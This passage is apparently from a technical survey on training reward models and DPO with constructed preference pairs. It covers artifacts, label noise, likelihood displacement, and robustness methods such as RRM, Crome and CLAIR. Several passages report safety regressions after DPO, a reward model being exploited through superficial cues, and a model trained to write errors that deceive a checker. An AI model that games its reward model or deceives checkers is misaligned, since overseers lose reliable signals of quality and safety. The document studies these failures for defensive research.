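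The experiment trained very small models to imitate corrected solutions, rather than training them on preference pairs. It doesn't contradict RISE, whose edited steps raised accuracy about as much as real mistakes did. RISE trains a model to write the right step, which it can learn to do without recognising wrong ones. The experiment's result is more worrying for reward models and critics, which have to recognise errors. A separate checker may catch errors that the model writing the solution misses, but a checker built from a similar model will probably miss the same ones.

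### Taking errors from the model itself

One remedy is to use the model's own errors. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) samples many solutions to each math problem and uses a verifier to look for wrong ones that resemble correct reasoning but contain a decisive flaw. These become the rejected answers. But the labels then depend on the verifier, so the method loses some of the independence from judges that makes constructed labels attractive.

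*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one model to write reasoning errors that deceive a process reward model, while the reward model learns to detect them. As the reward model improves, the first model has to write errors that are harder to find. A mathematical solver was 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average with the resulting reward model than with the strongest existing one, and 5.3 points more accurate on tasks unlike those in training.

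Unlike Wu and colleagues' random planting, adversarial training finds errors that the checker misses. But the solver wouldn't necessarily make those errors, so a designer still has to test the checker on the solver's own mistakes.

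## What training extracts from a constructed pair

The learner gets only two answers and a label, with no explanation of why one answer is better, whether the designer plants an error, cuts off an ending or uses a weaker model. The learner can reduce its loss by using any difference between the answers that predicts the label, and a short calculation shows how much weight each difference receives.

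### Only differences earn weight

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features,

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y),

where the features φ might include whether the arithmetic is right, how long the answer is and whether it contains a list. Let Δ be the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is then −log σ(w · Δ), and a training step of size η changes the weights by

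η (1 − σ(w · Δ)) Δ.

The factor in brackets is the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. It starts at one half and shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. The direction of the step depends only on Δ, so a feature that is the same in both answers gains no weight, however much the designer cares about it.

In a neural network the features change during training, but the same formula holds at each step if φ is the gradient of the score. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) applies this idea to DPO and gives a programming example. The task is to return the largest number in a list, so the correct code is max(xs). If the rejected code is min(xs), the pair contrasts the largest number with the smallest. If the rejected code is max(0, max(xs)), both answers compute the largest number and differ only in the rejected code's incorrect lower limit of zero, which changes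 the result when every number is negative.

Artifacts earn weight in the same way as quality does. Let the first feature be quality, which is 1 for a sound answer and 0 for a flawed one. Let the second be cleanness, which is 0 if the answer contains an odd phrase that the editing model tends to use and 1 if it doesn't. The phrase appears in every rejected answer, but the edit does real damage in only 80% of pairs and leaves the other 20% as good as before. The average difference is (0.8, 1), so one step of size 1 from zero gives

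w = ½ · (0.8, 1) = (0.4, 0.5).

This reward model ranks every constructed pair correctly. But in a natural pair, the sound answer may happen to contain the odd phrase while the flawed one doesn't. If the sound answer then scores 0.4 higher on quality and 0.5 lower on cleanness, its total is 0.1 lower, and the model ranks the flawed answer higher.

Longer training makes this worse. Once the model ranks most pairs confidently, the 20% of pairs that differ only in the phrase keep pushing up the weight on cleanness. If training takes small steps, the weight on quality is only about 2.5 when the weight on cleanness reaches 5. The model then gives the sound answer in the natural pair about a 7% chance of being better.

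An artifact can gain weight even if it appears in only some pairs. If bold text is 50 percentage points more common in the chosen answers, the first training step gives it a weight of 0.25, more than half the weight on quality in the example.

A reward model that has learned to rely on the artifact may still rank many natural pairs correctly, because the artifact's effect cancels when both answers have it or neither does. The risk is greater when reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores, because a language model can usually add or avoid a phrase more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

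### Scoring answers by how they were made

Training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. With constructed labels, this regression learns to tell originals from degraded answers. Let p⁺(y | x) be the probability that the process behind the chosen answers produces y, and p⁻(y | x) the same for the rejected answers. If the two answers in each pair are independent draws, Bayes' rule gives the reward with the lowest possible loss:

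r(x, y) = log(p⁺(y | x) / p⁻(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The reward model's score is the log-odds that the answer is an original. If a phrase occurs in 5% of originals and 0.5% of degraded answers, and is unrelated to everything else in them, its presence adds the natural log of that ratio, ln 10, or about 2.3 points. Pan and colleagues' formula for the best DPO policy contains the same ratio, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

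The data barely constrain the score for answers that neither process would produce. Both processes give these answers a probability close to zero, so the score depends on how the network happens to generalize. Many of a trained model's own mistakes are probably of this kind, which may explain why critics trained on planted errors can miss natural ones.

The formula is only approximate for edited copies, because the rejected answer depends on the chosen one. More generally, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) warns that fitting a Bradley–Terry model may not recover the preferences in a dataset if those preferences don't have the structure the model assumes.

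Language models are well suited to detecting edits. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), edits to short factual texts lowered their log-probability by about 1.2 nats per token in every model tested, making each token about a third as likely on average. A reward model built from a language model can therefore recognise many edited answers by how unusual they are, without finding the planted flaw.

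### How the corruption determines the lesson

Smith and Eisner (*Contrastive Estimation*, 2005) trained a model on sentences paired with deliberately damaged versions, long before anyone used such pairs to train chatbots. The model had to label the part of speech of each word in newspaper text. The training sentences had no labels, but a dictionary listed the possible labels for each word.

For every real sentence x, they defined a neighbourhood N(x) that contained the sentence and its damaged versions. Training maximised the real sentence's share of the total score,

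u(x) / Σ u(x′),

where u is a positive score and the sum covers every sentence x′ in the neighbourhood. With a single damaged version, this share equals σ(log u(x) − log u(x′)), which is the Bradley–Terry probability. The gradient is again a difference between features. It subtracts their average over the neighbourhood from their average for the real sentence.

The table shows the percentage of ambiguous words that the model tagged correctly after training on 96,000 words. Random guessing would score 35.1%. The usual method, expectation–maximization, raises the probability of real sentences without comparing them to a chosen set of damaged ones.

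| Sentences in the neighbourhood | Correct tags |
|---|---|
| Any sentence of the same length | 78.9% |
| One word deleted or two neighbours swapped | 75.2% |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 74.7% |
| One word deleted | 59.9% |
| A run of words deleted | 57.3% |
| None (expectation–maximization) | 60.9% |

Swapping words worked much better than deleting them. Smith and Eisner explain that deleting a word often does very little damage, so the order assumption is weak for those examples. They add that a model can account for why no word should be missing without using the familiar parts of speech. Deletion therefore also violates the relevance assumption, even when it spoils the sentence.

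The neighbourhood of all sentences of the same length scored highest, but it depended on a complete dictionary. Smith and Eisner repeated the experiment on 24,000 words with simpler tags and added spelling features to the model. When they removed the dictionary entries for words that occurred fewer than three times, accuracy over all words fell from 91.9% to 73.6% for same-length sentences, but only from 90.9% to 89.5% for swaps. These figures are for the best training settings, which they chose using labelled data.

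The model trained against other sentences of the same length could lower its loss by learning which words are common, because those sentences contain different words. It learned word frequencies more accurately than the model trained on swaps, but they were little use for tagging. A swapped sentence has the same words as the original, so word frequency cancels and the model has to learn about word order.

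### From three headings to eighty-one

DPO can also extend a difference far beyond the values in its training pairs. Geng and colleagues showed this using the number of bold section headings in an answer, which a program can count. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training. They trained it on answers with two or three headings and measured how many it wrote for new prompts.

| Training | Headings per answer |
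|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with two headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings to three | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with three headings to another | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model towards the number of headings in the examples. Imitating answers with three headings reduced the number it used, but training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two increased the number until the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed anything, so the increase came from the difference between the answers and not from DPO itself.

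A score with a fixed weight per heading explains this result, because it rises as much for the eighty-first heading as for the third. The training pairs show that one more heading is better, but none of them shows the model when to stop adding headings.

Delta learning relies on this effect, but training can amplify an artifact in the same way. Real pairs usually differ in many features at once, so each feature probably has a smaller effect than in this experiment.

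### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

In safety training, pairing answers from different sources can produce a low loss but a less safe model. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on several kinds of pairs for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. Some pairs had constructed labels. The rejected answer was the trained model's own, and the chosen answer came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the original dataset, where a person had preferred it. In other pairs, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool.

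They then tested each model on 100 harmful requests designed to get around its safety training, and GPT-4o scored how harmful each reply was from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of replies with the worst score, averaged over the six models.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer from the original dataset | The model's own | 57% |
| Larger open model's answer | The model's own | 55% |
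| GPT-4o's answer | The model's own | 54% |
| Best of six similar-sized models' answers | Worst of the same pool | 28% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | Original human-labelled pairs | 26% |
| Best of all eleven models' answers | Worst of the same pool | 22% |
| Best of the model's own answers | Worst of its own answers | 14% |

When Wang and colleagues applied the methods to general prompts, the results were almost equal on tests of knowledge and common sense. A designer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the difference in safety.

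When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the DPO loss fell close to zero within the first few steps. A linear classifier also separated these chosen answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly, but its scores for the two overlapped much more in pairs made from the model's own answers. The researchers conclude that the models learned superficial differences instead of safe behaviour.

Across the models and datasets, safety was highest after training on pairs that the classifier could separate moderately easily, as measured by its loss. Pairs that were very hard to separate produced less safe models, perhaps because their answers hardly differed in safety or had inconsistent labels.

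This is good evidence that easy separation is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that separation caused the harm. The pairs with the best safety results also had labels from a reward model that scored answers for safety. In the GPT-4o pairs, no one checked whether the model's own answer was unsafe. If both answers were good refusals, training would have pushed the model away from its own way of refusing. The pool of eleven models supports this explanation. Its answers came from many models, but its labels came from judging the answers, and its results were much closer to those from the model's own answers.

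Obvious cues such as length, formatting and relevance didn't explain the failure either. One model gave harmful replies to 51% of requests. Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers changed that rate to 49%, removing formatting marks raised it to 60%, and matching the answers' relevance to the prompt gave 53%. A designer therefore can't assume that removing a few known artifacts will make the pairs safe to use.

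A text's style can reveal which system wrote it. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined preferences between descriptions of emotions from seven systems, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies identified the system for 99.5% of texts. A predictor that used only length and the system's identity scored 65.8 at predicting the preferences, compared with 66.5 for a language model trained to judge the texts. If labels are constructed by always preferring a stronger model's text to a weaker model's, recognising which model wrote each text would be enough to predict every label.

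### Planted cues don't always lower accuracy

Scale AI's experiments gave a more mixed result than the worked example, which makes artifacts look almost inevitable. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) put misleading patterns into 10% or 90% of the training examples for three Llama models. They compared supervised fine-tuning on correct answers with DPO and with KTO, which learns from answers individually marked good or bad.

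Some patterns added an irrelevant cue to the correct answers, such as a date or a common word. Others restricted the correct answers, for example to numbers from 1 to 5, so the training data covered only a small part of the task. Testing every combination of nine patterns, two rates, three methods and three models required 162 trained models. The table shows average accuracy with the pattern in 10% and then 90% of the examples.

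| Pattern in the correct answers | Fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: a common word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics: only results from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions about a text: a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions about a text: evidence late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
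| Questions about a text: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

DPO's accuracy fell by at most three points on each of the nine patterns. Fine-tuning collapsed when the answer was nearly always "no answer", since a model that imitates this reply can't answer the question. But fine-tuning beat DPO on most of the document questions at either rate.

DPO may still have learned the cues despite these results. The tests counted correct answers, so a model that learned to add a needless date to every correct answer would keep its score. The chosen answers were also correct and the rejected ones incorrect, so training rewarded correctness along with the cue. Words such as "the" and "in" appear in most solutions anyway, so the model could gain little by adding them.

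The experiments also didn't compare the trained models with untrained ones. Models trained with DPO or KTO scored about 30% on nearly all the document questions regardless of the pattern, so the training may have changed them little. The results show that a strong artifact in the data doesn't necessarily ruin a model's answers. An artifact is most likely to do so when using it conflicts with giving a good answer.

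### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

Random errors in the labels are much less harmful than artifacts. If a share p of the labels is reversed at random, the average difference in the first training step becomes

(1 − 2p) × the original average difference.

With 30% of labels reversed, the step points in the same direction but is 40% as long. If p is the fraction of labels reversed, training needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2p)² times as many pairs to find this direction as reliably as it would with no reversals. That is about six times as many at 30%, and at 50% the labels contain no information.

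In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested how wrong labels affect reward models, using four public preference datasets and models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance hardly changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% reversed, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy.

The lower figure can mean that a model does little better than guessing, which gives 50% accuracy. If the best accuracy was 70%, a model that kept 78.9% of it would be right 55% of the time. Accuracy also doesn't measure loss of confidence. Shen and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities moved closer to 50% as the errors increased, though most pairs stayed in the right order.

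*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured this loss more directly on about 160,000 pairs with human labels. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average lead of the chosen answer halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong. For a model with 2 billion, it halved at 32.6%. The first-step formula predicts that it halves at 25%. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 points, which most developers would hardly notice.

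Random labels do less damage than reversed ones, since half of them are right by chance. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on graded preferences scored 84.3% on RewardBench with clean data, 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, and 75.7% when half were.

These results are only partly reassuring about constructed labels. If a degradation usually improves poems and damages everything else, and 10% of the pairs are poems, only about 10% of the labels are wrong. But a reward model that can distinguish poems from other texts may learn to score the worse poem higher nearly every time, and the correct labels on other texts won't fix that error.

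Wu's experiments confirm that it matters which pairs are mislabeled. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in score nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left most of it intact. After the first change, the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean data, compared with 23% after the second. A weak degradation is most likely to produce wrong labels on close pairs, where they do the most harm.

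Random errors can also make the model rely more on artifacts. As Wu reversed more labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

### Why DPO can make both answers less likely

DPO poses a further problem that reward-model training doesn't, because its loss can fall while the language model becomes less likely to produce either answer in the pair. This happened to the Tülu student when both answers came from much larger models. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the pair doesn't determine which ones.

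Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and explain it using the model's word vectors. A model predicts the next word by comparing its internal representation of the prompt with a vector for each possible word. DPO moves this representation in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Every other word whose vector points the same way also becomes more likely.

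In a simplified example, three words lie on a single scale of agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Preferring "No" to "Never" gives a difference of −1 − (−2) = 1, which points towards agreement. If the word vectors stay fixed, a step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −2, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by 1. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", but only "Yes" has a higher score than before.

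The same displacement happened in real models. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten such prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. Llama 3 8B became much less likely to answer "Yes" after training to prefer it to "No", but much of the probability went to other spellings such as "yes".

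Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% after DPO on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests. Training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

Pairs with similar internal representations caused the most displacement. The researchers measure this with a score, CHES. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal vectors at each position of the chosen answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

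CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺.

A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. Filtering out high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly raises the chosen answer's probability.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both probabilities also fell on test prompts, so the effect isn't limited to the training pairs. Training models to prefer shorter chains of reasoning can make them reason worse, which *ChainPrune* (2026) attributes to the tendency of both probabilities to move together.

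This creates a conflict. A light edit changes little, which protects the isolation assumption but makes the two answers very similar. Such pairs may be safer for training a reward model, which doesn't have to divide a fixed amount of probability among all possible answers. Shen and colleagues found that choosing pairs with less similar answers made little difference to reward models with at least a billion parameters, though it often helped their model with 350 million.

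### Checks before and after training

An easy first check is to train a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected answers, using only the answers and not the prompts. Curci and colleagues did this with logistic regression on 11 formatting features of each answer. They kept all answers to the same prompt in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier couldn't benefit from training on one answer to a prompt and being tested on another.

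A designer can first train a classifier to identify the degraded example from length alone, then add formatting, word frequencies and finally a small language model. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error near 50% is about 1.6 points, so even 55% accuracy is probably not chance. The first classifier that does well narrows down which features contain the cue.

Some flaws, such as a broken sentence or a wrong sum, are visible without the prompt, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the pairs are bad. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that reward models could pick out good mathematical solutions almost as well when the question was cut short. The check is most informative when the flaw should depend on the prompt, as with a good answer to the wrong question. If a classifier can recognise those rejected answers without the prompt, it is relying on an artifact.

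A more sensitive version uses the model's internal representations. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) subtracts the rejected answer's representation from the chosen answer's and trains a linear classifier on the difference. It also includes a copy of each difference with its sign and label reversed, so the classifier can't succeed by always predicting the same label.

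A classifier can separate the original answers from the degraded ones without showing what distinguishes them. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a classifier seemed to recognise three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each kind came from a different dataset, and accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance, once the researchers removed information about the source, the number of options and the answer length. Constructed pairs have the same problem because the label always matches the source. To find out whether a cue matters, the designer has to remove it and test again.

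The next check is to train a second model on the same pairs with the labels reversed. If both models improve on a benchmark, the gain probably comes from seeing the texts, not from the preference labels. A large difference between the two models doesn't show that they learned about quality, because reversing the labels also reverses whether training favors the artifacts. Pairs of equal quality provide another comparison, as in the heading experiment.

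To separate the two, the designer can change a suspected cue while keeping the meaning. For example, a program can add bold text to the worse answer, or a model can reword the better one, and the reward model should still prefer the better answer. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) make such changes during training and record how far the score difference moves and how often the preference flips. They then give less weight to the most sensitive pairs.

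A sudden drop in the training loss can also be an early warning that the reward model is learning surface patterns. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the loss on the pairs with the strongest preferences quickly fell to zero as this happened. Softer labels, which set the target probability below 1, kept the loss above zero and improved the model's results. A sudden drop is a reason to inspect the pairs, though it may only mean that the planted flaws are obvious.

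Checks on constructed pairs cannot replace a test on natural ones. A suitable test set contains answers that the trained model wrote, with labels from people or from known correct results. In the worked example, the reward model ranks every constructed pair correctly. But if the odd phrase appears at random in half of natural answers, the model ranks only 75% of natural pairs correctly, because the phrase counts against the better answer in a quarter of them.

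The model gets every pair in that quarter wrong, which the 75% overall accuracy doesn't show. The designer should therefore report accuracy separately for pairs where the suspected cue favours the better answer and pairs where it favours the worse one. Labelling 400 natural pairs would cost around $520, at about $1.30 per human label. The standard error would be about two percentage points for overall accuracy and up to five for accuracy on a quarter of the pairs.

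The final test should compare the trained model's answers using a judge or measure not used in training. In Wu's experiment, damaged reward models chose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half the training labels reversed, the chosen answers scored no better than random ones on a reward model trained on clean labels, but the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

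## Building pairs in which only the intended quality changes

Removing artifacts one at a time works only for artifacts the designer has noticed. A reward model gives weight only to features that differ within a pair, so a more general remedy is to keep unwanted differences out of the pairs, as RLCD tried to do with matched prompts, or to add pairs in which those differences don't predict the label.

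### Answers borrowed from other questions

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that both answers in ordinary preference data address the prompt, so a reward model can often pick the chosen one by its length or format without using the prompt. Their method, RRM (robust reward model), adds pairs without writing or judging any new text.

RRM shuffles the dataset twice, so that each prompt has its own two answers and four borrowed from other prompts. It labels both of the prompt's own answers as better than any borrowed one, and any two borrowed answers as tied. This gives 14 new pairs per prompt, eight with a winner and six ties.

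Suppose every chosen answer in the original data contains bold text and no rejected answer does. Of the eight new pairs with a winner, two have bold text only in the winner, two only in the loser, and four in both answers or neither. The average difference in bold text between winner and loser falls from 1 in the original pair to 1/9 across that pair and these eight, so bold text gains much less weight in the first training step. In four of the six ties, only one answer has bold text, so the ties push against any weight it gains.

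Liu, Xiong and colleagues used Gemma-2-9b-it to train pairwise models, which read two answers together and predict the better one. They trained a plain model on about 700,000 preference pairs, and a second model, RRM, on those pairs plus new ones where the plain model's prediction was wrong by at least 0.2. RRM scored 84.15% on RewardBench, up from the plain model's 80.61%. Accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.58% to 90.62% on reasoning. A DPO student trained with RRM's labels wrote shorter answers than one trained with the plain model's labels, and had a length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 of 52.49%, compared with 33.46% for the other student.

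They also added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers as a deliberate artifact. When the resulting reward models picked the best of several answers, RRM chose ones with this opening less often than the plain model did.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues prove that their pairs leave no causal link from artifacts to the label, but the proof covers only artifacts that work the same way under every prompt. A reward model could give every on-topic answer ten points, add one for bold text, and give every off-topic answer zero. It would fit all the new labels but still use bold text to choose between two on-topic answers, which is the choice that matters. The results with the planted opening suggest that real models don't fully behave this way.

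Some of RRM's labels may also be wrong. If a user asks for something dangerous and the dataset's rejected answer complies, a refusal taken from another prompt would be a better reply, but RRM labels the dangerous answer as better because it is on topic.

### Rewriting one attribute at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which combines ties with targeted edits. Given a prompt and its two answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash names five attributes that determine quality and lists what raises or lowers each one. It then rewrites the chosen answer to make one attribute worse and the rejected answer to make one better, with instructions to change nothing else. Crome labels the chosen answer as better than its degraded version, and the improved answer as better than the rejected answer it came from.

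In one example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming. The attributes are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. To lower accuracy, the model replaces the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat with the claim that they "make the sky brighter".

For the ties, Crome takes two answers to the same prompt, either originals or rewrites, and pairs them with an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the reward model should score them equally. The combined loss is

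L = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) − (λ/2) Σ (log σ(d) + log σ(−d)).

The first sum covers the original and rewritten pairs, and the second covers the ties. Here d is the difference between the two scores, and λ is the weight on the ties, which was 1 in the experiments. A tie adds 0.69 to the loss when the scores are equal and 1.55 when they are three points apart. The paper prints the tie term with the opposite sign, which would push the scores of tied answers apart, but its description shows that this is a misprint.

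The rewriting model's habits appear in the rejected answer when it degrades a good example and in the chosen answer when it improves a poor one. Using equal numbers of both kinds of pair therefore also cancels these habits in the average difference between chosen and rejected answers.

The table shows RewardBench accuracy, averaged over three runs, for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT and trained on UltraFeedback. The scoring models rate each answer separately and are trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

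| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, plain | 81.22 | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.54 | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 |
| Pairwise, Crome | 87.84 | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 |
| Scoring, plain | 79.14 | 97.26 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 |
| Scoring, RRM | 83.46 | 97.21 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 |
| Scoring, Crome | 85.46 | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 |

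Crome's lead comes mainly from safety and reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues tested three base models, each as both a pairwise model and a scoring model. Crome beat RRM on safety and reasoning in all six cases, but RRM did better on ordinary chat in five and on difficult chat in three.

Some of Crome's lead over RRM probably comes from information Gemini adds, since RRM only reuses existing answers. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT named the attributes and wrote the edits, the pairwise Crome model scored 85.15% and RRM scored 82.53%. This lead was about half as large as with Gemini, and RRM scored higher on difficult chat.

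Crome also scored higher when the test answers changed in form but not in meaning, for example through paraphrasing or extra punctuation. Its pairwise model scored 72.71%, compared with 64.68% for RRM and 59.97% for the plain model. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, it scored slightly lower than the plain model, 74.02% against 74.55%. A small loss there would be expected if some of those labels reflect artifacts that Crome has learned to ignore.

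A harder test is to let the reward model choose among many answers to harmful requests. Crome slowed the decline in safety as the number of candidates grew, but didn't prevent it. From 2 candidates to 32, the rate of picking a harmful answer rose from 32.18% to 39.39% with Crome and from 32.76% to 42.11% with the plain model.

### How much the ties add

When Srivastava and colleagues trained with the degraded and improved pairs but no ties, the reward model did worse than every version with ties. They also tried two other kinds of tie:

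- A paraphrase ties with the original answer.
- A rewrite of the rejected answer that matches the content of the chosen one, but keeps its own style, ties with the chosen answer.

Unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, while matched content did best on the test with changed wording. Matched content closes the loophole in RRM's labels because both tied answers are on topic. But the tie label is wrong if the rejected answer is still worse than the chosen one after the rewrite, and the researchers found that the match was imperfect.

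Ties mattered much less in RRM. Without them, the DPO student's length-corrected win rate was 51.73% instead of 52.49%, and its score on the conversation test MT-Bench was slightly higher. This is probably because RRM's pairs with a winner already balance most artifacts. Crome's rewritten pairs don't, because some features change along with the attribute. For example, a more complete answer is usually longer.

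### A theorem that assumes the problem away

Srivastava and colleagues prove that targeted edits let a model learn what matters even when there are a great many spurious features, the paper's term for artifacts. In the proof, every attribute is either present or absent. The true reward is a weighted sum of k quality attributes and products of two of them, while the learned reward may also use ℓ spurious features. Each edit flips one quality attribute and keeps the others fixed. The error in the learned weights is then, with high probability, at most

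4√2 · W · (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ) / m)),

where m is the number of edited pairs and W is the total size of the true weights, leaving out the largest ones, up to about k/80 of them. The number of spurious features enters only through a logarithm. With k = 5, going from 100 spurious features to 10,000 only doubles the number of pairs needed to keep the last term the same.

The other term, 4/k, doesn't shrink with more data. For the five attributes that Crome uses per prompt, it is 0.8, and k/80 is less than one, so W includes every weight. The bound is therefore at least 4.5 times W. A model with all its weights set to zero would have an error of at most W, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful here. The theorem also assumes that the learner sees the exact difference in true reward, but a preference label gives only the direction of that difference.

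The proof also assumes that changing a quality attribute never changes a spurious one, so the spurious ones mostly cancel. Yet the paper justifies its ties on the grounds that some spurious features get "dragged along" when a quality attribute changes. The theorem therefore applies to rewritten pairs in which no spurious attribute changes with quality. The poor results without ties suggest that real rewrites don't meet this condition, so the evidence for Crome comes from its benchmark results rather than the proof.

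### Improving an answer instead of degrading it

A minimal pair can also be made by improving an answer instead of degrading one. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called CLAIR. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes an answer, which becomes the rejected one, and GPT-4-turbo revises it as lightly as possible to make the chosen one. In one case, Llama wrote that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris, and GPT-4-turbo corrected this to three. But it also added a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital", which the answer didn't need.

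Pairs described as minimally different can still differ a lot. The two answers in a CLAIR pair share 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 39% for two separate Llama answers ranked by a judge. RISE plants errors with much smaller edits.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs for the same 32,000 prompts. They trained Llama with DPO and with their own loss, APO-zero, which is

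−σ(h(y⁺)) + σ(h(y⁻)), where h(y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

DPO depends only on the difference between the two h terms, while APO-zero separately raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over 18 checkpoints on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

| Pairs | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
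|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | −1.68 | 2.77 | 2.93 | 4.39 |
| Llama's own answers, judged | 0.56 | 2.71 | 0.02 | 2.19 |
| Other models' answers, judged | −0.74 | 2.85 | −1.99 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer over Llama's | −6.94 | −4.40 | −2.72 | −12.02 |

The first and last rows give the clearest evidence for small edits. In both, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers and Llama wrote the rejected ones, but GPT-4-turbo made light revisions in the first row and answered from scratch in the last. The light revisions improved Llama in three of the four columns, while the answers written from scratch made it worse in all four.

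CLAIR's advantage over judged pairs depends on the loss. It had no advantage with DPO, perhaps because two answers are most likely to lose probability together when they are similar. The paper's headline gain of 7.65 points comes from the best single checkpoint trained with APO-zero. The best checkpoint trained with DPO gained 0.55 points on the same test.

No experiment here varies only whether the edit improves or degrades the original. Crome's ablations change the ties but not the mix of improved and degraded pairs, and CLAIR has no degraded version. In earlier comparisons, improving and degrading worked about equally well for tutors' replies, but GPT-4 was much better at damaging clinical summaries than at improving them. Almost any model can make a good answer worse, but improving one requires a model that can write something better, which is hard to find when the original comes from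 the strongest model available.

The direction of rewriting also determines whether the reward model learns to prefer the rewriting model's habits or to avoid them. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it has to change. When it degrades a good answer that contains typos, the rejected version has fewer typos than the chosen one, so the reward model learns to prefer typos. Improving an answer has the opposite effect. Crome's mixture should cancel this effect, but in CLAIR the revising model's habits all appear in the chosen answers.

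### Testing whether an edit is minimal

Reber and colleagues show how much an unnoticed change can affect a reward. In film reviews that began with a vowel, they added typos to 30% of the words. They then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening back, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the rise came from the typos GPT-4o had removed.

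Their solution is to compare the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite, since rewriting removes typos from both. They use this to measure what existing reward models respond to, but a designer could build training pairs the same way. A model would degrade an answer and then restore it, and the designer would use the restored version as the chosen answer instead of the original. The model's habits cancel out if they are equally strong when it degrades and when it restores. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. This method adds the risk that the model may not fully repair the damage.

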